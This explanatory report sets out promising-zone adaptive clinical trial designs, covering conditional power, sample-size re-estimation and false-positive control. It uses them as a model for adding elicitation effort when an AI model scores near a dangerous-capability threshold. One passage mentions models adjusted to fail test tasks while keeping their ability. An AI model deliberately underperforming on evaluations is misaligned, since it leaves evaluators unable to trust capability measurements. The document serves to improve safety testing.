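# Adding elicitation effort when an AI model scores near a capability threshold, on the model of promising-zone clinical trials

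## What are promising-zone designs, and why compare them with AI capability testing?

A promising-zone design is a clinical trial design in which investigators look at the results partway through and enrol more patients only if those results are encouraging but inconclusive. It is a type of adaptive design. Applied Clinical Trials' *Sample Size Re-Estimation as an Adaptive Design* (2021) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration defines adaptive designs as those that allow for planned changes based on accumulating data. Evaluators of AI models face a similar decision about whether to stop or continue testing when a model's score is close to a level that would call for stronger safeguards.

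Two invented examples show the similarity. In the first, a company tests a drug on 400 patients, half of whom receive a placebo. At the halfway point, with 100 patients in each group, 59 have recovered on the drug and 50 on the placebo. The drug is ahead by 9 percentage points, but the company had planned for a gap of 14. If the second half goes like the first, the final result will fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. With 800 patients, a 9-point gap would meet that standard.

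A laboratory tests a new model on 100 difficult hacking tasks. It has decided beforehand that any model able to solve half of them needs tighter security before release. When the evaluation budget runs out, the model has solved 45. The laboratory can report a score below the threshold and release the model, or it can pay for more tasks, or better tools and more computing time, to see whether the score stays below it.

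### How a trial reaches a verdict

A trial tests whether the data are strong enough to reject a null hypothesis, usually that the drug does nothing. A useless drug will sometimes beat a placebo because, by chance, more of the patients who would have recovered anyway were assigned to it. Concluding that a drug works when it does not is a false positive, or type I error. The planners set the permitted rate of false positives, written α, before the trial begins. A common choice is 2.5% for a test of benefit only, so 1 useless drug in 40 would still pass.

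Power is the probability that a trial detects a real effect of a stated size. The 400-patient trial has power of about 80% if the drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 64%, as the company assumed. If the drug raises it only to 59%, power falls to about 44%, so a drug that helps 9 patients in every 100 would fail its trial more often than not. Enrolling more patients raises the power because chance variation averages out over larger groups. But the planners must choose the number of patients before they know how large the effect is.

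An interim analysis, a planned look at the results before all the data are in, gives them a second chance to choose the sample size. They usually use it to compute conditional power, the probability that the trial will succeed given its interim result, assuming the interim estimate is the true effect. For the invented drug, conditional power is about 42% at the planned 400 patients and about 76% at 800. Both figures are uncertain because they depend on an imprecise estimate. With 100 patients in each group, the estimate of 9 points has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or much larger than the company had hoped.

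### The promising-zone idea

Sample size re-estimation means changing a trial's planned size based on its interim data, and the promising-zone design is a restrained form of it. Before the trial starts, the planners divide the possible interim results into ranges. If the results are poor, they add no patients, because extra patients would probably go to waste. If the results are very good, the planned number is enough. The planners enlarge the trial only if the results fall between these ranges, in the promising zone, and only up to a maximum set in advance. The idea goes back to *Increasing the sample size when the unblinded interim result is promising* (Chen, DeMets and Lan, 2004), which showed that enlarging a trial after seeing which group is ahead does not produce more false positives if it is done only when conditional power is above 50%. Investigators can then use an ordinary final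 test. *Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising* (Mehta and Pocock, 2011) turned this into a practical guide, with examples from a neurology trial and a cardiology trial. Mehta and Pocock favored the design because it lets a sponsor pay for a small trial first and invest more only after seeing promising results.

The invented drug, at 42%, would not qualify under the 2004 condition. According to *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size* (2013), Mehta and Pocock also explored results below 50%. Statisticians still disagree about whether the design is a good use of patients, and in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*, Jennison and Turnbull warn of its pitfalls.

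### What a model scores and what it can do

In AI testing, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Evaluators cannot observe such a capability directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that they usually measure a model on proxy tasks that should give strong evidence of where it stands. The paper lists the abstractness of many thresholds as one reason it is hard to establish that a model has reached one. The pass mark of 50 tasks in the invented case is therefore a judgement, and a rule about scores "near the threshold" can be no more reliable than that judgement.

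The score also depends on how hard the evaluators try to get the model to show what it can do. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, software around the model, more computing time or fine-tuning (further training on the kind of task in question). One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, calls for several of these methods, with resources that reflect those of the relevant attackers. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, gave two reasons for the effort. First, users of a widely deployed model will try many ways of getting more out of it, and nobody can easily put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling will achieve. Second, a developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails the particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active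 elicitation makes this harder to do.

Extra effort can greatly raise a model's measured capability. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It limited their computing by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models could complete hacking tasks 80% of the time if the tasks would take a skilled person up to an estimated 2 hours or so. With 50 million tokens, that estimate rose to roughly 14 hours. If a score is still rising when the evaluation stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

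Evaluators have a measured score, but they want to know the model's fully elicited capability, which is the success rate it would reach with the best elicitation within some stated maximum effort. With a preset budget, they fix the amount of effort in advance and don't change it in response to the scores. METR's 2024 procedure did this in its test stage. Evaluators first worked on elicitation using a separate set of development tasks, then ran the test tasks with a set token budget and number of runs. AISI has noted that in hacking tests, a low budget risks understating the model's capability, while a high one risks paying for tokens that reveal nothing further.

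*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluators who lack the budget for a full test and drop the hardest tasks first. The threshold was set at tasks that take a person roughly two weeks. When the simulated evaluators judged models by a weighted success rate, those with smaller budgets were later to notice that a model had crossed the threshold, and sometimes missed it entirely. The delay disappeared when they instead fitted a curve relating success to task length, even on a small budget. This weakens the case for simply spending more, because a better analysis of the same data removed the delay. But the simulated models always performed at their true ability, and Bova left the effect of elicitation to later work. A curve fitted to the scores of an under-equipped model cannot show how the model would have scored with better equipment.

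### Where the comparison holds and where it is doubtful

Evaluators could replace the preset budget with an escalation rule, written in advance, that requires more effort when a score falls in a stated range, called the escalation zone. The parts of a promising-zone trial would correspond roughly to the parts of such a test as follows.

| Promising-zone trial | Capability test with an escalation rule |
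|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | Effort spent on tasks, runs and elicitation |
| True effect of the drug | Fully elicited capability |
| Success: concluding that the drug works | Concluding that the model has crossed the threshold |
| Interim analysis | A look at the score after the first planned round of effort |
| Promising zone | Escalation zone |
| False positive | False alarm: failing to clear a model that is below the threshold |
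| Missing a real effect | Missed crossing: concluding that a model is below the threshold when it is at or above it |

The match between patients and effort is the weaker part of the table. Adding another 400 patients makes the estimate of a drug's effect more precise without changing the effect itself. Repeat runs of an evaluation work the same way. If the laboratory ran its model on 300 more hacking tasks with nothing else changed, the margin of error around 45% would shrink from about 10 points to about 5, but the expected score would not change. Added elicitation, meaning new methods or more attempts, tools or computing time per task, can change the score itself, perhaps from 45% to 60%. This is like raising the dose halfway through the trial. The mathematics behind the promising zone assumes that the dose stays the same, so its guarantees do not carry over to added elicitation without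 further argument.

The errors also differ in their consequences. Drug trials put their strictest limit on false positives, because these leave the public paying for useless medicines. The planners in the invented trial held that error to 2.5% and accepted a 20% chance of missing the effect they hoped for. In a safety test, the counterpart of a false positive is a false alarm, which delays the developer and leads it to add safeguards the model did not need. If the test misses that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer releases a dangerous model without those safeguards. An evaluator who copied the trial's error limits unchanged would guard most strictly against the less harmful mistake.

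For both reasons, the escalation rule rests on an analogy that needs testing. Past promising-zone trials can suggest how to write such a rule and what might go wrong with it, but they cannot show that it would catch dangerous models more often than a preset budget would.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Seven searches of research preprints and the web in October 2026 found no proposal that evaluators add elicitation effort when a model scores near a dangerous-capability threshold. The searches did not cover the text of developers' safety frameworks, so this finding applies only to the research literature. That literature does include a fast-growing body of work on when to stop testing.

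*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, 2026) borrows most closely from clinical trials. It applies the group sequential design, a trial plan with a large maximum size and fixed rules for stopping early at interim analyses. One rule ends an evaluation once a model's score is confidently above or below a chosen threshold, and another ends it when a meaningful difference has become unlikely. On results for 206 models that handle images and text, stopping at a margin of 2.5 points either way cut the cost by 80%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of questions fixed beforehand. An evaluator who watches the results and stops when they look precise enough needs an interval that stays valid at every stopping point. In both papers the savings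 come from ending a test sooner, and neither has a range of scores that triggers a larger test than first planned.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method closer to a promising-zone design. Pilditch's software, written at AISI, keeps sampling where a model's results remain uncertain and stops where they have settled. Across nine trial settings, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation. As a safeguard, when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the uncertainty as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues longer and a rare success is more likely to appear. But the software decides when to stop based on the precision of the estimate, regardless of how close the score is to a threshold. If a model solved 45% of the hacking tasks very consistently, the software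 would stop as soon as the uncertainty interval was narrow enough, whereas an escalation rule would require more work on that model.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation more efficient, lists "escalate" as a possible outcome of a staged test, alongside "accept", "reject" and "abstain". According to the survey, staged methods direct effort to where it can still change the result, but models of nearly equal ability may need almost the whole benchmark anyway.

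The only rule found that calls for more testing near a pass mark comes from general practice. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises. Before running any model, Epstein wrote down three possible outcomes for the best one. If the whole 95% interval around its accuracy lies above the pass mark, models pass, and if the whole interval lies below, they fail. If the interval includes the mark, the rule is to add questions and give no verdict. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, fell into this third category, scoring 92.7% with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, against a pass mark of 95%. Epstein reports having raised the mark from 90% after seeing earlier results. The interval includes both marks, so the change did not affect the outcome, but a safety rule that let evaluators change the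 mark after seeing the scores would be of little use.

Unlike the trial designs, his rule also doesn't limit how much testing it can require or control the error rate when an evaluator checks the results, adds questions and checks again. A high score on his benchmark is desirable, so the mistake to avoid is passing a model that knows too little. The extra questions would be repeat runs, which narrow the interval around 92.7% but don't change the model's prompts or tools.

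## How does a promising-zone trial decide how many patients to add?

Epstein's rule for the clinical benchmark did not specify how many questions to add. In a promising-zone trial, the planners decide how to set the number of added patients before the first patient enrols. Mehta and Pocock's guide gives a formula for calculating the new number of patients from the interim result. One of its worked examples is a trial of a schizophrenia drug whose outcome was each patient's improvement in points on a symptom scale.

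### What the planners fix in advance

The planners begin by designing an ordinary trial. In the schizophrenia example, they expected patients' improvements to have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and they chose a one-sided test for benefit with α set at 2.5%. With 442 patients split equally between the drug and its comparator, this trial has 80% power if the drug's true advantage is 2 points.

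To this they added an interim analysis of the first 208 patients, a cap of 884 patients (twice the planned size) and a target of 80% for conditional power. They set the limits of the three zones by the conditional power the trial would have if it stayed at 442 patients:

- **Unfavorable (below 36.5%):** the trial continues to 442 patients.
- **Promising (from 36.5% to 80%):** the trial grows to the size that brings conditional power up to 80%, or to 884 patients if that size is above the cap.
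- **Favorable (80% or more):** the trial continues to 442 patients.

The promising zone's lower limit is 36.5% because, with this interim size and cap, starting there lets investigators use an ordinary final test without exceeding the permitted false-positive rate. The invented drug trial described earlier had a conditional power of 42%, so it would count as promising under these limits.

The planners could define the same zones on another scale, such as the interim difference between the groups. In this trial, a conditional power of 36.5% corresponds to a difference of about 1.22 points, and 80% to about 1.84 points. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats the choice of scale as relatively unimportant, as long as the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) has properly evaluated how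 the design performs.

The more recent *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) advises that, before the trial starts, a sponsor should state and justify the smallest and largest possible sample sizes, the rule for choosing between them and the method of analysis. It is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The ICH endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the FDA issued it that September, marked as not for implementation.

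The maximum trial size needs a medical justification as well as a financial one, because a bigger trial can reach statistical significance with a weaker effect. The schizophrenia drug would need an observed advantage of about 1.4 points with 442 patients, but only about 1 point with 884. Planners who set the cap at 884 therefore have to decide whether a 1-point improvement would matter to patients.

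### The calculation

The formulas use the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Schizophrenia trial |
|---|---|---|
| n | Patients in the interim analysis | 208 |
| N | Planned total | 442 |
| M | Cap on the total | 884 |
| σ | Standard deviation of individual improvements | 7.5 points |
| zα | z-score the final result must reach, given α | 1.96 |
| zβ | Margin needed for the target conditional power | 0.84 |
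| d | Interim difference in average improvement between the groups | Unknown until the interim analysis |
| Φ(x) | Probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x | |
| h | z-score the remaining patients must reach | Calculated from d |
| CP | Conditional power at the planned size | Calculated from d |
| N′ | New total before applying the cap | Calculated from d |

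A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that difference. When α is 2.5%, the trial succeeds if its final z-score is at least 1.96.

The first step is to work out how well the remaining patients have to do:

h = [zα√N − d·n/(2σ)] / √(N − n)

The term zα√N is the total the whole trial needs, and d·n/(2σ) is the amount the first n patients have already contributed. Dividing the shortfall by √(N − n) gives h, the z-score that the remaining patients must reach on their own. Suppose the interim difference is 1.5 points. The trial needs 1.96 × √442, or 41.2, and the first 208 patients have contributed 1.5 × 208/15, or 20.8, which leaves a shortfall of 20.4. With 234 patients to come, h is 20.4/√234, or about 1.33.

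The second step gives the probability that they will reach it:

CP = Φ[d√(N − n)/(2σ) − h]

If the drug's true advantage is 1.5 points, the expected z-score for the remaining 234 patients is 1.5 × √234/15, or about 1.53. The actual z-score will vary around this by chance, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score is 0.20 above the required 1.33, so conditional power is Φ(0.20), or about 58%, which puts the trial in the promising zone.

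The third step finds the new total:

N′ = n + [(2σ/d)(h + zβ)]²

For an 80% chance of success, the expected z-score of the later patients must exceed h by 0.84 (zβ), because a standard normal variable falls below 0.84 about 80% of the time. The expected z-score grows with the square root of the number of patients, so the number needed is the square of 2σ/d times h + zβ. Here 2σ/d is 10 and h + zβ is about 2.176, so their product is about 21.76, and its square is a little over 473. The trial therefore needs 474 patients after the interim analysis, for a total of 682, which is 240 more than planned and below the cap.

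In the last step, the committee applying the rule sets the total number of patients to the smaller of N′ and M. Outside the promising zone, it leaves the total at N.

The formula for N′ keeps h at the value set by the original plan. But an ordinary final test weights every patient equally, so enlarging the trial slightly changes the result needed from the later patients. With this test, 682 patients give a conditional power of about 78%, just short of the target.

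Repeating the calculation for other interim differences gives the sizes below, rounded up to a whole patient.

| Interim difference (points) | Conditional power at 442 patients | Total from the formula | Total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 35% | Not used | 442 |
| 1.25 | 39% | 1,039 | 884 |
| 1.30 | 42% | 948 | 884 |
| 1.40 | 50% | 798 | 798 |
| 1.50 | 58% | 682 | 682 |
| 1.60 | 65% | 591 | 591 |
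| 1.70 | 72% | 518 | 518 |
| 1.80 | 78% | 460 | 460 |
| 1.90 | 83% | Not used | 442 |

Near the bottom of the zone, the formula gives totals above the cap of 884 patients. At 1.25 points, the trial would need 1,039 patients to reach 80% conditional power. With 884, it reaches about 73%. The cap applies to every promising result below about 1.34 points.

The trial's size falls smoothly back to 442 patients at the top of the zone, but at the bottom it doubles from 442 when the interim difference rises from 1.21 points to 1.22. Without a lower limit or a cap, the trial would soon become impractically large. An interim difference of 1 point would require 1,763 patients, and half a point would require more than 8,700. If the drug were doing worse than the control at the interim analysis, no number of extra patients would reach the target, because the calculation would assume that the drug was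 truly worse.

### Why a small change in the interim result matters so much

When the interim difference falls from 1.5 to 1.4 points, the total sample size rises from 682 to 798 patients. With 104 patients in each group, a single patient on the drug who improved by 10 points less would lower the interim difference by about that much. A 10-point gap between two patients is not unusual when the standard deviation is 7.5.

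The size is this sensitive because the formula uses d in two ways. First, d measures what the first 208 patients have contributed, so a lower d means the later patients must together contribute more. Second, d is the assumed true effect of the drug, so a lower d also means each later patient is expected to contribute less.

The promising-zone formula uses the difference seen in the first patients twice, as the result so far and as the assumed true effect. If the first patients had shown a difference of 1.4 points but the planners still assumed a true effect of 1.5, the new total would be 722 patients. If the first patients had shown 1.5 but the planners assumed 1.4, it would be 752. Using 1.4 for both, as the formula does, gives 798. The assumed effect matters more because the number of later patients needed is inversely proportional to its square.

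That assumption is also the less reliable of the two. After 208 patients, the standard error of the interim difference is about 1.04 points, so an estimate of 1.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 3.5.

The same interim difference of 1.5 points can justify very different trials, depending on which true effect the planners assume:

| Assumed true effect (points) | Conditional power at 442 patients | Total needed for 80% | Conditional power at 682 patients |
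|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 38% | 1,273 | 55% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 682 | 80% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 475 | 94% |

The enlarged trial therefore has its target 80% chance of success only if the true effect equals the interim estimate. If the true effect is the 2 points in the original plan, the rule has added about 200 more patients than needed to reach that target. If it is 1 point, the chance of success is only slightly above 50%.

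Chance also has a large influence on which zone a trial lands in. The promising zone runs from 1.22 to 1.84 points, which is less than one standard error wide. If the drug truly has the planned 2-point advantage, the interim result will be favorable about 56% of the time, promising 21% of the time and unfavorable 23% of the time. Even then, the trial is slightly more likely to miss out on extra patients because of a poor interim result than to receive them. Because the rule adds patients so seldom, it raises this trial's overall power by only a few percentage points.

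The planners can reduce the uncertainty by holding the interim analysis later. Waiting for 332 patients, three-quarters of the planned total, would lower the standard error to about 0.82 points, but it would leave less time to act on the result. The FDA's E20 draft notes that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when patients enrol quickly relative to the time needed to measure the outcome. In such a trial, most of the planned patients may have joined before the first results are ready.

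### Who sees the interim results

Calculating d requires knowing which patients received the drug. In a blinded trial, the patients, the investigators treating them and the sponsor don't know this while the trial is running. The FDA's E20 draft recommends leaving the job to an independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no conflicts of interest, play no part in running the trial and come from outside the sponsor. Many large trials already have such a committee to monitor patients' safety, which can also decide the sample size.

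The committee looks at the results for each group, applies the rule and recommends a sample size. The sponsor sees the recommendation but not the results. Confidentiality agreements and written procedures keep the data within the committee. The draft also advises sponsors to go through the rule with the committee, so that its members understand and agree to it before they see any results.

How freely the committee may depart from the rule depends on the final test. The draft generally favors statistical methods that leave room for judgment, since the interim data might show an unexpected safety problem. But some methods control false positives only if the committee follows the rule exactly, and a protocol that uses one should make this clear. A promising-zone trial with an ordinary final test uses such a method. If the committee enlarged the schizophrenia trial at a conditional power of 20%,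 using the ordinary test would no longer be justified.

The sponsor and investigators are kept uninformed because people who know how a trial is going may run it differently. Doctors might enrol different kinds of patients or score symptoms more generously. They might also take a small early difference as proof that the drug does not work, even though the estimate is too imprecise to show this. Enrolment could then slow, and patients already in the trial could stop taking the drug or drop out. The FDA's draft describes such effects as hard to predict and impossible to adjust for afterwards.

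### What the new size reveals

Keeping the data within the committee does not fully solve this problem, because the new size depends on the interim result. The FDA's 2019 guidance warns that anyone who knows a rule based on conditional power, and knows the size it produced, can easily work back to the interim estimate. For the schizophrenia trial, rearranging the formula for N′ gives

d = 53.03 / [√(N′ − 208) + 13.60]

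The constants 53.03 and 13.60 depend only on numbers that the planners fixed before the trial. An investigator who hears that the new target is 682 can subtract 208 to get 474, take the square root to get 21.77, and add 13.60 to get 35.37. Dividing 53.03 by 35.37 gives 1.5 points, the estimate the committee was supposed to keep secret.

An outsider can infer less from the other possible sizes. A target of 884 means the estimate was between 1.22 and 1.34 points, still a narrow range and well short of the 2 points in the plan. If the target stays at 442, the estimate was either below 1.22 or above 1.84, and an outsider cannot tell which.

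Some trials avoid the problem by changing their size for a different reason. The FDA guidance describes a trial of the drug eliprodil in patients with severe head injuries, whose planners were unsure how many patients on placebo would recover to each of three levels. At the interim analysis, the investigators looked at outcomes without separating the two groups and raised the sample size from 400 to 450, so the new size did not reveal whether the drug was ahead.

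A similar look at the schizophrenia trial's data could have corrected a wrong guess about the standard deviation. If the true standard deviation were 9 points instead of 7.5, the trial would need 636 patients to have 80% power to detect a 2-point effect. But pooled data cannot show that the drug's effect is smaller than expected, which is the possibility a promising-zone design addresses.

For trials that do use the interim effect, the FDA's E20 draft suggests allowing only a few sizes, so that a wide range of interim estimates leads to the same one. The schizophrenia trial, for example, could have allowed only 442, 663 and 884 patients. Promising estimates above about 1.52 points would lead to 663 patients, and lower promising estimates to 884. An investigator who learned the new size would then know only that the estimate lay in a range about 0.3 points wide.

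This secrecy requires extra patients. At an interim difference of 1.5 points, the trial would grow to 884 patients instead of 682, and at 1.8 points to 663 instead of 460. But the simpler rule loses little useful precision, because the original formula assigns different sizes to estimates of 1.5 and 1.6 points even though a difference of 0.1 is only about a tenth of the standard error.

The draft also suggests keeping the details of the rule out of the trial protocol, which investigators can read. The sponsor can put them in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, open only to designated staff outside the team running the trial. Participating hospitals do not need to know the new total. The sponsor can tell them that enrolment has not yet reached its target, or give each hospital or region its own target.

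The sponsor cannot hide everything, because patients must receive enough information to give informed consent and someone has to order enough of the drug for a larger trial. According to the draft, even rigorous procedures may not fully protect a trial, so it calls for a check when the trial ends. If the drug's advantage among the first 208 patients differed unexpectedly from its advantage among later patients, the sponsor would have to discuss possible reasons, and the difference could affect how regulators interpret the result.

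## How is the false-positive rate kept under control?

The committee in a promising-zone trial can enlarge the trial after seeing which group is ahead. If it does this without restrictions and the final test is the usual one, a useless drug passes more often than planned, even when every patient's data are sound. According to the FDA's 2019 guidance, the false-positive rate can more than double. Trial statisticians prevent this by changing the final test or by restricting when the committee may add patients.

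### Why a larger trial can produce more false positives

Suppose the schizophrenia drug does nothing. Before the trial starts, it has a 2.5% chance of passing. After the interim analysis, its chance depends on the results from the first 208 patients. If they show an advantage of 1.5 points, the later patients need a z-score of 1.33 (the h of the size formula), which a useless drug reaches 9.1% of the time. If they show an advantage of 0.5 points, the later patients need 2.24, and the chance is about 1.25%. Statisticians call this chance the conditional error. Its average over all the interim results that a useless drug could produce is exactly 2.5%.

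Changing the trial's size changes the conditional error. Suppose the committee sees the 0.5-point difference and doubles the trial to 884 patients. The weak early results then make up less than a quarter of the data, so under an ordinary final test the later patients need a z-score of only 1.97. The useless drug's chance of passing rises from 1.25% to 2.4%. After a difference of 1.5 points, enlarging the trial to 682 patients lowers that chance from 9.1% to 8.1%, because the extra patients reduce the weight of the lucky early results.

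A committee that enlarged the trial after weak results and kept its size the same after strong ones would therefore raise the conditional error in some cases and never lower it, so the average would exceed 2.5%. In the schizophrenia trial, which must have between 442 and 884 patients, the worst possible rule for choosing the size would raise the false-positive rate to about 3.1%.

Without those limits the inflation can be larger. Proschan and Hunsberger derived the worst case in *Designed extension of studies based on conditional power* (1995). They assumed an ordinary final test and a sponsor who could choose any number of later patients, including none:

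largest false-positive rate = α + exp(−zα²/2)/4

With α at 2.5%, zα is 1.96 and the second term is about 0.0366, so the rate reaches about 6.2%.

The formula has a simple geometric explanation. Write Z₁ for the z-score of the patients before the interim analysis and Z₂ for the z-score of those after it, and treat the pair as a point on a graph. For a useless drug, the points scatter evenly in all directions around the origin. The sponsor's best choice depends on Z₁:

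- **Z₁ is 1.96 or more.** The sponsor stops and claims success. This happens with probability α.
- **Z₁ is between 0 and 1.96.** The best total size is n(1.96/Z₁)², which lowers the score needed from the later patients to √(1.96² − Z₁²). The drug then passes if Z₂ is positive and the point lies outside a circle of radius 1.96. The probability of this is exp(−zα²/2)/4 − α/2.
- **Z₁ is negative.** The sponsor enrols so many new patients that the early ones hardly matter, which gives the drug a fresh 2.5% chance. Since Z₁ is negative half the time, this adds α/2.

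The sum of the three probabilities is the formula above. No real sponsor could enrol an unlimited number of patients, but the calculation shows how much protection a test would need if the choice of sample size were unrestricted. The FDA points out that halving α, the usual correction for testing twice, is too weak. With α at 1.25%, the worst-case false-positive rate is still 3.3%. An ordinary test would need a final z-score of about 2.35 to be safe against every choice of sample size, and this would cut the 442-patient trial's power from 80% to about 67%.

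### The weighted test

Cui, Hung and Wang offered a cheaper solution in *Modification of sample size in group sequential clinical trials* (1999). Investigators calculate separate z-scores for the patients before and after the interim analysis, then combine them with weights that the planners fixed before the trial:

Z = √(n/N) · Z₁ + √(1 − n/N) · Z₂

The trial succeeds if Z is at least 1.96. In the schizophrenia trial, n is 208 and N is 442, so the weights are 0.686 and 0.728. These weights stay the same whether 234, 474 or 676 patients join after the interim analysis.

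The test works because a z-score adjusts for the number of patients. If the drug has no effect, Z₂ follows the standard normal distribution whatever sample size the committee picks, and the interim result has no influence on it. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so Z also follows the standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.96 2.5% of the time.

After an interim difference of 1.5 points, Z₁ is about 1.44. The later patients then need a z-score of (1.96 − 0.686 × 1.44)/0.728, or 1.33, which is the value of h in the original plan. The sample-size formula assumes that h stays fixed, and the weighted test keeps it fixed, so 682 patients give the full 80% conditional power.

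Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, presents the weighted test as one of a family of combination tests. Each stage of the trial yields a p-value, the probability that a useless drug would do at least as well as the drug did in that stage. Investigators combine the two p-values by a rule set in advance. The weighted test first converts them to z-scores. An older combination test, which Bauer and Köhne published in 1994, multiplies them. With α at 2.5%, the trial succeeds under the older test if the product is below about 0.0038. After an interim difference of 1.5 points, the first p-value is 0.075, so the second must be below about 0.051. Under the weighted test, the second could be as high as 0.091.

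Jennison stresses that, whichever rule the planners choose, they must not change the weights in response to the data. If the committee enlarged the trial to 682 patients and updated the weights to match, the new weights would be 0.552 and 0.834. The result would be the ordinary z-score for all 682 patients, and the false-positive rate would no longer be protected.

Müller and Schäfer (2001) developed a more general method, the conditional error principle. The committee first calculates the conditional error, which is the chance that a useless drug would pass the original trial given the results so far. It may then redesign the rest of the trial in any way that does not raise this chance. Because this condition applies to every possible interim result, the overall false-positive rate cannot rise above α.

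For an interim difference of 1.5 points, the original trial has a conditional error of 9.1%. The committee can enrol any number of later patients and test them at the 9.1% level, which again requires a z-score of 1.33. In this simple case the principle and the weighted test give the same decision. The principle also covers more complicated changes, such as adding an interim analysis or moving a scheduled one.

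The common complaint about the weighted test is that patients who join after the interim analysis count for less than earlier ones, even when they show the same improvement on the same drug. Each later patient has about 70% of the influence of an earlier one in a trial of 682 patients, and 59% in a trial of 884.

The weighted test can disagree with an ordinary analysis of the same data. Suppose the first 208 patients show a difference of 1.5 points and the next 474 show 0.94. The weighted z-score is about 1.98, so the trial succeeds, but pooling all 682 patients in the ordinary way gives 1.93, and the trial narrowly fails. The unequal weights also waste some of the information in the data, which is one of the inefficiencies that critics see in these designs.

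### The ordinary test after a promising result

Chen, DeMets and Lan wanted to keep the ordinary test, in which every patient counts equally. Their 2004 result permits this if the committee adds patients only when conditional power is at least 50%. The reason becomes clear from the final z-score that an ordinary test would need in order to leave the conditional error unchanged:

c = [h√(N′ − n) + d·n/(2σ)] / √N′

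The numerator adds what the first patients have already contributed to what the later patients must contribute at the original h. Dividing by √N′ turns the sum into a z-score for the whole trial. If c is below 1.96, investigators can safely use 1.96, because it is stricter than the trial needs. If c is above 1.96, then 1.96 is too lenient.

With an interim difference of 1.5 points and a new total of 682 patients, the later patients must contribute 1.334 × √474, or 29.04. The first patients have contributed 20.8. Dividing the sum, 49.84, by √682 gives a cutoff of 1.91. The ordinary test's cutoff of 1.96 is stricter, so using it does not raise the false-positive rate.

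If the difference is 0.5 points and the committee doubles the trial, the later patients must contribute 2.24 × √676, or about 58.25, because the first patients contributed 6.93. Dividing the sum by √884 gives a final cutoff of 2.19. Using 1.96 instead would give a useless drug almost twice the chance of passing that it had under the original plan.

| Interim difference (points) | Conditional power at 442 patients | New total | Final z-score needed | Is 1.96 safe? |
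|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4% | 884 | 2.19 | No |
| 0.96 | 20% | 884 | 2.04 | No |
| 1.25 | 39% | 500 | 1.97 | No |
| 1.25 | 39% | 884 | 1.95 | Yes |
| 1.50 | 58% | 682 | 1.91 | Yes |

Conditional power is 50% when the interim difference is about 1.4 points, which is also the difference that all 442 patients would have to show for the trial to succeed. If the interim difference is larger than that, adding any number of patients makes a useless drug less likely to pass, because the new patients would show no difference on average and would pull the overall result down.

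If the first patients are behind that pace, a small increase in trial size makes a useless drug more likely to pass, because it dilutes a poor start. But enlarging the trial also lowers the difference needed for a significant result, to about 1 point with 884 patients. A difference of 1.25 points among the first patients is behind the pace for a trial of 442 but ahead of it for a trial of 884. A large enough increase can therefore bring the conditional error back below its original level. In the two rows for 1.25 points, an increase to 500 patients is unsafe, but an increase to 884 is safe.

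Gao, Ware and Mehta used this fact in *Sample size re-estimation for adaptive sequential design in clinical trials* (2008) to extend the 50% result to lower values. The lowest permitted conditional power depends on when the interim analysis happens and how much the sample size can increase. Mehta and Pocock's guide tabulates the limits, which for an α of 2.5% and a target of 80% are as follows.

| Share of planned patients in the interim analysis | Cap of 1.5 times the planned size | Cap of 2 times | Cap of 3 times |
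|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 41% | 36% | 31% |
| 75% | 38% | 33% | 30% |

The schizophrenia trial has its interim analysis just before the halfway point and can grow to at most twice its planned size. Its lower limit of 36.5% is close to the 36% in the table. Under the trial's full rule, a useless drug passes about 2.45% of the time, slightly less than the planners allowed, so the ordinary test is a little stricter than necessary.

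These limits hold only if the committee follows the size formula. If a committee saw a conditional power of 39%, which is in the promising zone, but added only 58 patients because the sponsor could not afford 442, the test would be too lenient. The weighted test doesn't have this problem, because its weights are correct whatever size the committee picks and whatever its reason.

### Tests that stay valid whenever the trial stops

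The weighted test in this form allows one interim analysis and one change in sample size. If the enlarged trial ended in another near miss and the sponsor added patients again, investigators would need another correction. Tests based on e-values don't have this restriction, so an investigator can look at the data after every patient and decide each time whether to stop or continue.

An e-value measures evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose she starts with £1. Patients join in pairs, one on the drug and one on the comparator, and the gambler bets at even odds that the patient on the drug will improve more. She stakes 20% of her money each time, so a win multiplies her capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the drug is useless, she wins half her bets, and on average her capital stays at £1. If the patient on the drug does better in 60%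 of pairs, her capital typically grows by about 2% a pair and reaches £40 after roughly 180 pairs.

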